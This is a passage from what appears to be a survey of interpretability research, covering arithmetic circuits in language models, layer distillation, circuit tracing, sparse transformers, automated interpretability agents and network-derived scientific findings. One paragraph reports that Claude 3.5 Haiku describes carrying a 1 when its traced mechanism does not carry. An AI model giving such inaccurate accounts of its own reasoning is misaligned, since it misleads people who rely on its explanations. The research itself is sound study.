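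For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 has 36 at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the total is 0.95 of a turn, the position of 95. The other two circles indicate an odd number and a multiple of 5. Suppose each circle scores a candidate answer by the cosine of the candidate's angle from the correct position, with the four circles weighted equally and the line ignored.

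| Candidate answer | Total score |
| --- | --- |
| 95 | 4.00 |
| 85 or 105 | 3.81 |
| 75 or 115 | 3.31 |
| 93 or 97 | 1.49 |
| 94 or 96 | 1.12 |

The closest rivals are wrong by exactly 10. They match the right answer on three circles and are only slightly off on the fourth.

### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They worked with a replacement model containing 30 million features and traced which of these led to the answer. The result was two paths that run in parallel:

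1. **Rough size.** Features for approximate values of the two numbers activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60". This activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. **Last digit.** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

The two results then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough estimate is 3 too low, but the answer is still correct because the estimate only has to be off by less than 5.

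The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums. These paths have no step for carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens, as people do on paper. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They suggest that the model learned to give such explanations from its training text, separately from learning to add.

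The same feature is active in many texts that aren't about arithmetic, such as a list of references that includes volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team replaced the feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This fits the account, because 9 + 9 ends in 8 and the rough size should stay the same.

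Anthropic's researchers also intervened on the original sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and suppressing those for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91. Both times only the last digit changed, as the account implies, though the account didn't predict which wrong digit would appear. These tests covered individual prompts and give no overall figure for how much of the model's addition the two paths explain.

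### How far the circuit accounts agree

In all three circuit accounts, several partial results appear at the last position in the prompt and together favour one number. The period-10 circle carries the same information as Claude's last-digit path, while the line and the period-100 circle carry information about size. Nikankin and colleagues' rules also use both kinds of information, since some depend on remainders and others on ranges of values.

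Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of a more complex mechanism. The activity of a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't repeat every 10 or 100 numbers, and Anthropic's researchers found important features that waves don't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock could be one of several methods a model uses at once.

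Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models doesn't explain their disagreement. The range of problems may explain some of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark concentrated on sums of numbers below 100, where the helix works best. When they tried other problems, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix. Nikankin and colleagues covered all four operations and larger numbers, and found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it.

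The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm, as it was with the Clock and the Pizza. Rules about last digits and ranges can together implement a single procedure, even if they look unrelated to someone who sorts the neurons one by one. The helix account is more specific, and therefore easier to refute, because it describes how the rules fit together.

Research from 2026 suggests that whether a model uses these circles to add depends on the model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that probes fitted to the circles during ordinary addition could also steer Llama's answers to questions about cyclic concepts, which were not used to fit the probes. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports that changing a number's position on the circles changed the model's answer to match in 52% of attempts in Llama3.1-8B, but in only about 5%, close to chance, in Google's Gemma4-12B-it.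 Gemma's activations also contain circles, but most of the causal effect came from other directions. The helix would therefore describe Gemma's activations correctly but would not explain well how it adds.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokenizer, which splits numbers into tokens, determines whether the wave structure appears at all. When each number is a single token, several strategies are possible, and the representations vary at random with the training method. Kantamneni and Tegmark used single-token numbers, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so their findings may not apply to models that read one digit at a time.

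A model can also learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model learned to represent the carry explicitly at each space. According to the paper, this does not contradict the work on large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng et al. conclude that their models learned multiplication as a series of increasingly complex shortcuts, which is closer to the conclusion of Nikankin and colleagues.

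### Which account predicts a mistake

When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign that answers 10 too low are especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, as they should be if the model were failing to carry.

The helix explains the pattern better, since the answers 10 away lie closest to the right answer on the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same period of 10 in the model's logits. They also found that the logits tend to be slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why errors of −10 are more common than errors of +10. However, they worked out this explanation after seeing the errors, and it accounts for the typical size of a mistake but doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong.

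The two-path account also implies errors of 10. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of the correct 95. Errors of 10 therefore don't help us choose between the helix and the two paths. The two-path account does suggest that we could predict individual mistakes by finding the sums where the rough estimate is off by more than 5. Lindsey and colleagues tested the paths by interfering with them, but didn't compare them with a list of sums that Claude gets wrong.

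The bag of heuristics explained Llama3-8B's errors less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They had thought the model might fail where too few heuristics apply, but the failed prompts had more applicable neurons on average. The total boost these neurons gave to the correct answer was slightly smaller on the failed prompts, but this is close to restating that the model got them wrong.

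The distilled formulas are the only accounts that give a specific number for each question. They are also the easiest to test, since the multiplication formula implies large errors whenever the first number is 223 and almost none when it is 222. But they give no reason to expect errors of exactly 10, and a prediction based on a spike in a sine is unlikely to be correct.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats the carry as a continuous quantity that the model rounds, with some noise, to a whole number. This account could predict particular failures, because mistakes should be most common when the quantity is close to a rounding boundary, for example when the lower digits of two long numbers add up to just under or just over the amount that produces a carry.

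## Cost and coverage in large models

Addition is a small part of what a language model can do. To find out what a whole model has learned, researchers need a method that is practical to repeat and works on a large share of what the model does. Work on both formulas and circuits now includes some measurements of the resources a method needs and how much of the model's behavior it covers.

### Replacing layers with formulas

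Tan and colleagues tried to speed up Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an Alibaba language model with about 1.5 billion weights, by using symbolic distillation to replace some of its 28 MLP layers with formulas. Each layer takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. Symbolic regression is impractical with so many variables, so the team first compressed the data with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They then distilled each layer in the usual way, using text from Wikipedia, but described each input by its position along 32 directions and each output by its position along eight. PySR therefore had to find only eight formulas per layer, which it fitted to 6,000 samples. When the formulas replace a layer, a final step converts their eight values back into 1,536 numbers for the rest of the model.

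The team used perplexity to measure the harm from replacing each layer alone, then replaced layers together, starting with those whose replacement did the least harm. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The original model had a perplexity of 10.79.

| MLP layers replaced | Added perplexity with formulas | With compression only | With the layers deleted | Gain in speed with formulas |
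| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 | 9.8% |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

In the "compression only" column, the original layer still runs, but with compressed inputs and outputs. For one layer, this does as much harm as replacing the layer with formulas, so the harm comes from the compression, and a more accurate formula would hardly help.

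Deleting the layer is not much worse than replacing it with the formulas. By this measure, the formulas restore only about a fifth of what a single layer contributes, and about a third with four layers. Some of that recovery may have little to do with the formulas, because converting the eight values back normally adds the layer's average output, which deletion removes. The comparison doesn't include a layer replaced by its average output.

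With four or more layers replaced, the formulas outperform the original layers on the same compressed data, possibly because errors from earlier replacements push later inputs outside their usual range, where a simple formula is more stable than a full layer. This is useful for building a faster model, but it means the formulas do better partly because they behave differently from the layers they replace.

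The ten layers in this test are all from the middle of the model. Replacing the first layer alone added 107 points of perplexity. In the second layer, compression alone added 4.8 points but the formulas added 1,982, so compression isn't always the main problem. The harm also compounds when layers are replaced together. The increases from replacing the ten layers one at a time sum to 4.9 points on the validation text, while replacing all ten at once added 19.7 points on the test text.

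Tan and colleagues report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers are on the Pareto front for speed and perplexity, meaning that no similar model beats them on both. Their figures support this only up to four layers. With five, the perplexity is 14.21, the same as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is 14% faster. This comparison is rough because the two models split text into tokens differently. The method can therefore usefully replace about four of the 28 MLP layers, and it does not replace any attention layers.

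### Variables without names

A formula for one of these layers would be hard to read even if it were exact. Every symbol in m₂Δx/r³ stands for something a physicist can measure, whereas x₇ in a formula for a Qwen layer would be a weighted sum of 1,536 activations, giving the position along one direction of high variation. That direction may not match any single feature, and because of superposition it probably mixes many. Tan and colleagues offer these formulas as a way to save computation and don't interpret them.

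Unnamed variables are less of a problem when there are few of them and the compression loses nothing. Tan and colleagues show this with the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for convection with chaotic behaviour. They mixed its three variables at random into ten observed quantities, then trained a network to compress the ten back to three and predict how those three change. The formulas they distilled from the network are longer than Lorenz's equations because each learned variable is a mixture of the original ones, but after a linear transformation they trace the same two-lobed shape. The formulas had about twice the network's error on the training trajectory, but a much lower average error over 200 new trajectories.

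The compression worked because the researchers gave the network three dimensions, exactly as many as the system has. Nobody knows the equivalent number for a layer of a language model. The losses in Qwen suggest that 32 inputs and eight outputs are too few, but more variables would make the search much harder.

### Formulas for one neighbourhood

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that one formula may not describe a complex component everywhere, so they use formulas that hold only near a chosen input. SLIME, which Fong and Motani introduced in 2025, extends an older method called LIME. LIME makes small random changes to an input and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. SLIME instead fits a formula, using both random variations and real examples close to the chosen input.

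Tan and colleagues compared the two on eight datasets, choosing five inputs from each. The networks were small, and their inputs were ordinary quantities with names. For one district in a dataset of Californian house prices, SLIME's formula for the network's predicted price was

1.43 × (median income ÷ average household size) − 0.36 × average number of rooms.

This formula is easy to read but describes the network badly. Its R² in the neighbourhood was −0.17, so a constant equal to the average prediction would have fitted better. LIME did far worse, with −39.59. SLIME beat LIME on all ten inputs in the two datasets with numerical outputs, but four of its formulas still had a negative R². The two best reached 0.81, and each combines five of the eight input variables in a way that is hard to put into words.

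The paper's claim that SLIME wins on every measure is slightly too strong. On an income dataset, SLIME's average cross-entropy, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was worse than LIME's, mostly because of one input.

Local formulas are more accurate but cover less of the network's behavior. Each describes the network around a single input, so describing a language model would take an enormous number of them. The formulas would also need readable inputs, like those in a house-price dataset, which the inside of a language model doesn't provide.

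### Circuit tracing

Circuit analysts deal with the lack of named variables by training a second network to find some. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method that Anthropic's researchers used to find the two paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

1. **Train a transcoder.** This network has millions of features and learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive. In the version for Haiku, an average of 235 out of 30 million are active at each token.
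2. **Label the features.** Researchers look at texts that activate a feature and give it a name, such as "Texas".
3. **Build a replacement model for one prompt.** The transcoder's features take the place of the MLP layers. The researchers copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, from the original model. Wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, they add an error term that makes up the difference.
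4. **Draw the attribution graph.** With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. An arrow from one feature to another shows the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection.
5. **Prune the graph.** The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the parts that most affect the output.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate "say Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" receives 3 from Texas, 2 from the features for capitals and 1 from error terms. The graph then explains five sixths of the input to "say Austin", and the remaining sixth can't be interpreted.

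Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

The error terms guarantee that the replacement model in step 3 gives the same output as the original, so this agreement is not evidence that the features are right. A fairer test is to run the transcoder without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small 18-layer model, using tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement chose the same token 50% of the time. Its transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with three times as many features.

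Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say this figure is hard to quantify, and it depends on their judgement and choice of prompts, so it doesn't mean that they understand a quarter of what Haiku does. They add that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Researchers also have to train the transcoder, which is a large expense but only happens once per model.

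### Why most prompts gave less insight

A graph that copies the model's attention patterns does not explain why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku correctly answers "(B)", and the graph attributes this to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, because that happens through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added a way to explain attention patterns in terms of pairs of features.

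On unusual inputs, error terms can dominate the graph. Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

Features can also be too narrow. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active for all of them. Larger transcoders reproduce the model better, but their features tend to be more specialised, so researchers have to group them by hand and the graph isn't necessarily easier to read.

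The graphs predict some effects of interventions. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the 18-layer model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other features and the influence that the graph assigned. They also made the same changes to the original model and the replacement. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of features in a graph is less trustworthy than any single step in it.

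### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose parts are readable, so no transcoder is needed. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each layer's matrices. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

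The models were tested on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as many parts as it could by fixing their activations at their averages, while keeping the error below a set level. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

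The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them.

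Gao and colleagues used a circuit for closing lists to predict when a model would make mistakes. Python marks a list with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. With one opening bracket in ten tokens the average is 0.1, and with two it is 0.2. But two in 40 tokens gives only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one and close it with a single bracket. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

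This is better evidence of understanding than a circuit that only reproduces known behaviour, because Gao and colleagues worked out the failure from the mechanism. But the task is very simple, and they interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked easy. Each took about a day. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and they doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task beforehand.

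*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. Part of this gap is fundamental, since current hardware multiplies full matrices much more efficiently than matrices that are mostly zeros. Making a model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They conclude that the method can't fully explain the most capable models or produce readable ones of equal ability.

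Researchers have tried to connect a sparse model to an existing ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert activations between the two models at every layer. During training, they ran mixtures that switched from one model to the other partway through, and adjusted the sparse model and the bridges until the mixtures made predictions similar to the ordinary model's. A researcher can then change a readable part of the sparse model and use the bridges to carry that change into the ordinary model.

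In a four-layer ordinary model, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the wrong mark much more likely. A similar change had a weaker effect on another task, deciding whether a line of code ends in a colon. These tests show that the sparse model's variables have some meaning in the ordinary model, but not that both models use the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

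### Larger models and AI analysts

The number of weights in a model is a poor indicator of how well anyone understands it. Nikankin and colleagues' arithmetic study included a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights but covered only short sums. Researchers have studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, much more broadly, though still one prompt at a time. Public tools mostly support smaller models. Anthropic has released an open-source version of circuit tracing, which researchers have used on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Neuronpedia, a website for sharing interpretability results, has published replications by researchers from several organisations.

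If each circuit takes an expert hours or days, people can study only a tiny share of a model's behaviour. Automation could increase that share. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes programs that search for circuits from language models that describe the parts in words. A search program can be quite simple. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained an agent by trial and error to find circuits among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, with rewards based on the effect of ablating heads. Work on describing the parts is also becoming more experimental. The system in *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts to test them. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues use AI agents to read attribution graphs, so that a person can ask whether a prediction depends on irrelevant features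 and get an answer in words.

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a system, also called Mechanist, that automates the whole study. People set the goal and the criteria for success, and the system's agents propose a hypothesis, choose among 32 methods of analysis, run the experiments, check the results and revise.

One of its studies examined how models keep facts apart from other people's beliefs. A prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey, and then ask either where the final is or what James believes. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights, setting one attention head to zero cut accuracy on the belief questions from 0.86 to 0.34. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy on the factual questions from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 1.00. Setting random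 heads to zero had little effect.

The paper calls this a "mechanism theory of belief", but a simpler account would also fit these numbers. The first head might copy whatever answer the prompt mentions, and the other three might counteract the copying. Without those three, the model would always repeat "Los Angeles", which is the right answer about James but not about the final. The ablations show which heads matter, but finer experiments are needed to show what they compute. Strengthening the relevant heads also helped less in larger models, with a net gain in accuracy of 15.3% in a model with 410 million weights, 8.8% in Pythia-1B, and 3.5% in a model with 2.8 billion.

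The team also tested Mechanist's reliability by giving it the main claims of 16 interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and asking it to test them. Three human experts scored the data, design, execution and analysis of each attempt. Mechanist averaged between 83% and 92% on these four, about 9 to 13 points above Claude Code, a general coding agent. It scored only 67% on safety topics. The scores measure how well Mechanist tests an existing claim, which is easier than finding a new one that is true.

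Faster experiments create more results to check. Chenhao Tan argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that agents can already run such studies and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting their work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), by Bai, Baumgartner, Tan and colleagues, presents a system that examines an agent's code and data along with its written report. The system checks whether the experiments follow the plan and whether rerunning them gives the same results. These checks can catch a false report, but a reproducible experiment can still fail to distinguish between two mechanisms, as in the study of beliefs.

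### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Researchers disagree about whether the limited coverage so far is temporary or a sign that the goal is wrong. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott take the second view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large models to complex systems such as the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from a vast number of interacting parts. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp may have to leave out too much of a model that takes up terabytes, and they point to years of investment with little practical benefit. They would rather work top-down, studying and controlling the patterns of activity that represent high-level concepts without tracing every mechanism underneath.

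Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had itself worked on reverse-engineering models, reached a related conclusion in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now starts from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries simple methods first, and measures progress on tasks with checkable results. Under this approach, a circuit is worth tracing only when a simpler method, such as a linear probe, fails.

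The compression argument is strong against a complete, readable account of a whole model. It applies to formulas as much as to circuits. In the Qwen experiment, for example, the eight formulas for each layer lost most of what the layer contributed. The argument is weaker against explanations of single behaviours. Nine connections are enough to explain how one model closes a quotation, however many weights the rest of the model has. Nobody has shown that the behaviours people worry about, such as deception, also have small circuits, and Gao and colleagues concede that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

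Gao and colleagues still defend the ambitious goal and suggest two ways to pursue it. One is to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in the hope that their circuits also occur in ordinary models. The other is to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow and important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. The second is close to Google DeepMind's approach, since both start from a particular problem and don't try to explain everything, but Gao and colleagues would still look for the mechanism.

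The best reason to look for the mechanism is that understanding it may let researchers predict failures on inputs nobody has tested. A probe for deception might work on every available example and then fail without warning on a new kind. The bracket circuit did reveal an unexpected failure, which also appeared in ordinary models. That is a success for the ambitious approach, though on a task far simpler than anything a safety team needs to understand.

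Automation helps the defenders' case by reducing the work each analysis takes, but it doesn't by itself supply good parts to analyse. Gao and colleagues suspect that the lack of such parts limits automated interpretability, and they offer sparse circuits as one source. Symbolic distillation needs good parts too. Without them, an agent could run PySR on every layer of Qwen overnight and still produce only formulas about directions that nobody can name.

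## New scientific knowledge obtained from networks

Recovering Newton's law from a simulation shows that a method works, but it adds no new physics. A harder test is a problem whose answer is unknown. Attempts at such problems have so far produced a formula in cosmology, a tool for sorting blood cells, a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease and lessons for chess grandmasters.

### A formula for dark matter

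Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. It gathers in clumps called halos, whose gravity pulls in the ordinary matter that forms galaxies. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict the overdensity at each halo from the halos around it. Overdensity is the local density of matter minus the average density, divided by the average, so a value of 1 means twice the average density.

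The data came from one simulation of the present-day universe with 215,854 halos, each with a mass, a position and a velocity. The team linked halos within 50 distance units (one unit is about 3 million light years) and trained a graph network on the roughly 30 million links, with an L1 penalty on the messages. Only one of the 100 message entries varied noticeably. Unlike the bottleneck networks, this approach didn't require knowing the right width in advance.

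The team then distilled the message and node functions, combined the two formulas and refitted the constants. The result was

overdensity of halo i = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ),

where eᵢ is the sum, over all neighbours j, of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

M is a halo's mass, r is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are constants. Each neighbour contributes its mass plus a constant, weighted by distance, and the halo's own mass then scales the total.

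For comparison, the team fitted a formula like one a cosmologist might write by hand: C₁ + (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ) × (total mass of the neighbours within 20 units).

| Formula | What it uses | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | nothing | 0.421 |
| Hand-designed | masses and positions | 0.121 |
| Distilled, without masses | velocities and positions | 0.120 |
| Distilled, with masses | masses and positions | 0.0882 |

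The best distilled formula has a 27% lower error than the hand-designed one. The version without masses instead uses each neighbour's speed relative to the halo. This makes sense because heavier objects accelerate nearby matter more. This version is as accurate as the hand-designed formula and could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses.

The comparison is a little unfair to the hand-designed formula, which has three adjustable constants and a fixed radius, while the distilled one has seven constants. Overfitting is unlikely with so many halos, but a person allowed seven constants might also have improved on the old formula. Cranmer and colleagues showed that symbolic regression failed on raw data from their particle simulations, but they don't report trying it on the raw halo data, so the study doesn't establish that a network was necessary to find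 the new formula.

### What the constants reveal

Cranmer and colleagues explain the distance weighting by saying that closer halos should matter more, but the fitted exponent C₇ is 20.3, which makes the weight almost a step. If R is the distance at which a neighbour counts half as much as one right next to the halo, a neighbour at 0.8R counts 99% as much and one at 1.2R only 2%. The formula is therefore close to adding up the mass inside a sphere, as the hand-designed formula does, but with a slightly blurred edge.

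The distance R equals C₅^(1/C₇)/C₆, which is 0.071 in both the formula with masses and the one without. The paper doesn't give the units. If the team divided the positions by their standard deviation before training, as is common, R would be about 20 distance units, since the simulated cube is 1,000 units wide. That is the same as the smoothing radius the team chose for the hand-designed formula. The overdensity values in the data were already smoothed, so the distilled formula may partly reflect how the researchers prepared the data.

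The effect of the halo's own mass is harder to explain. A larger Mᵢ weakens the neighbours' effect in the more accurate distilled formula but strengthens it in the hand-designed one. Cranmer and colleagues say the new formula captures a known relationship between a halo's mass and its environment. They found its other differences from the old formula "very interesting, and less clear" and left them to a future astrophysics study.

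### Predicting the densest halos

Cranmer and colleagues also repeated the procedure without the densest fifth of the halos, those with an overdensity above 1. They trained a new network on the rest and distilled it into a formula, which had the same form as the first.

| | Error on the training halos | Error on the densest halos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Distilled formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

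The network's error more than doubled on the densest halos, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. As with the solar system, the formula departed from the network but described the world better. This would make sense if the formula mostly adds up the mass in a sphere, because more mass in a given volume means a higher density in both crowded and sparse regions.

This result comes from one split of one simulation, so it doesn't show that distilled formulas generally extrapolate better than networks. The densest halos also belong to the same simulated universe as the others. A simulation with a different amount of dark matter would be a harder test, and the formula's constants might need refitting.

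### Known nuclear physics inside a network

Researchers have also looked for scientific knowledge inside networks. The next four studies examine networks' internal representations, and some also test them by intervening on the network, but none traces a complete circuit from input to output.

In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N). As in the modular addition experiments, the networks received these numbers as unrelated symbols. The most important property was binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate protons and neutrons.

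Physicists have had a good formula for the binding energy of a nucleus since 1935. It treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid and has five terms. One grows with its volume, and the others correct for its surface, the electric repulsion between protons, any imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons, and the extra stability of paired particles.

The network arranged the neutron numbers along a helix, and did the same with the proton numbers. To find out what the helix does, the team changed its shape and ran the network on the altered embeddings. Stretching it shifted the predictions much as a larger volume term would. Widening it made the predicted binding energy fall more steeply on either side of the most stable nucleus, as a larger imbalance term would.

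The team also compared directions in the network's last hidden layer with known physical terms. One direction resembled the volume term, and another alternated between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern found in none of the five terms. It resembled a correction from the shell model, which explains why nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28 or 50, are unusually stable.

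A network developed something like these terms from data alone, which is impressive. But, as with the probes for ellipses and forces, the team could recognise only terms that physicists already had. The helix also partly reflects the training method, since a network trained without weight decay predicted about as well but had no helix. Kitouni and colleagues claim in their conclusion to have fully described the network's algorithm, but they write in their appendix that the path from the embeddings to the output is not completely clear.

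Kitouni and colleagues then combined this analysis with symbolic distillation, running PySR on two directions in the last hidden layer. The resulting formula for binding energy has a typical error of about 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the 1935 formula. Fitting formulas directly to the data gave considerably worse results for the same number of constants, so the network did help. However, the new formula includes the terms sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z) and 0.97^N, which have no obvious physical meaning, and Kitouni and colleagues acknowledge that it is less interpretable than the old one.

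### An algorithm taken from a model of cells

scGPT is a transformer trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, describes extracting from it a small program that places blood cells in order of development, from stem cells to mature types. AI agents first screened dozens of hypotheses about what scGPT's attention heads might encode, using fixed criteria for success. The development of blood cells was the first hypothesis to pass them all.

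The extracted program has three parts:

1. **Weights copied from scGPT.** Matrices from its attention heads transform a cell's gene activity, with no further training.
2. **A small adaptor.** This reduces the result to ten numbers. Kendiukhov trained it so that the distance between two cell types matches the number of developmental steps between them in a chart made by biologists.
3. **A readout for each task,** such as telling two types of immune cell apart.

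Kendiukhov compared the program with standard tools on how well their ordering of cells matched the known stages of development. The score ignores direction, because a method can find the right order but in reverse. The program's average correlation was 0.439, and the best existing tool, Palantir, reached 0.331. On classification tasks, the program was best at separating closely related immune cells, but other tools did better on several broader measures.

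The adaptor's advantage over Palantir in ordering cells is not very surprising, because the adaptor learned from the same kind of developmental chart that defined the right answers, whereas Palantir used only each donor's cells. The 88 test rounds also drew on only 15 different donors. A comparison with a small network trained directly on gene activity gives better evidence that scGPT's weights contribute something. The small network was better at identifying developmental stages but worse at separating the related immune cells.

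Kendiukhov also made the program smaller by keeping only one of scGPT's 96 attention heads, which didn't significantly reduce its classification performance. An even smaller but somewhat less accurate version consists of 64 factors, each linking a pattern of input genes to a pattern of output genes. When Kendiukhov removed each factor in turn, four of them accounted for 66% of the total damage to performance. These four correspond to recognisable groups of genes, such as those active in particular immune cells. They aren't enough by themselves, since accuracy at assigning cells to the main branches of development fell from 0.820 to 0.572 when only these four remained.

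These ablations tested the extracted program, so they show how the program works but not how scGPT uses that attention head. The biology was also mostly known, since the developmental chart came from biologists. Biologists gain a fast and compact tool, which Kendiukhov calls the first competitive, biologically useful algorithm extracted from such a model by mechanistic interpretability. Earlier results were mostly negative on the separate question of whether these models also encode which genes control which others.

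### A possible sign of Alzheimer's disease

The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it. With an added classifier, Pleiades can detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its attempt with Prima Mente to find out which signals the model relies on.

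The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Linear probes could recover both methylation and DNA fragment length from the model's last layer. The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features. They estimated each feature's effect on the diagnosis from how sensitive the output was to that feature. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

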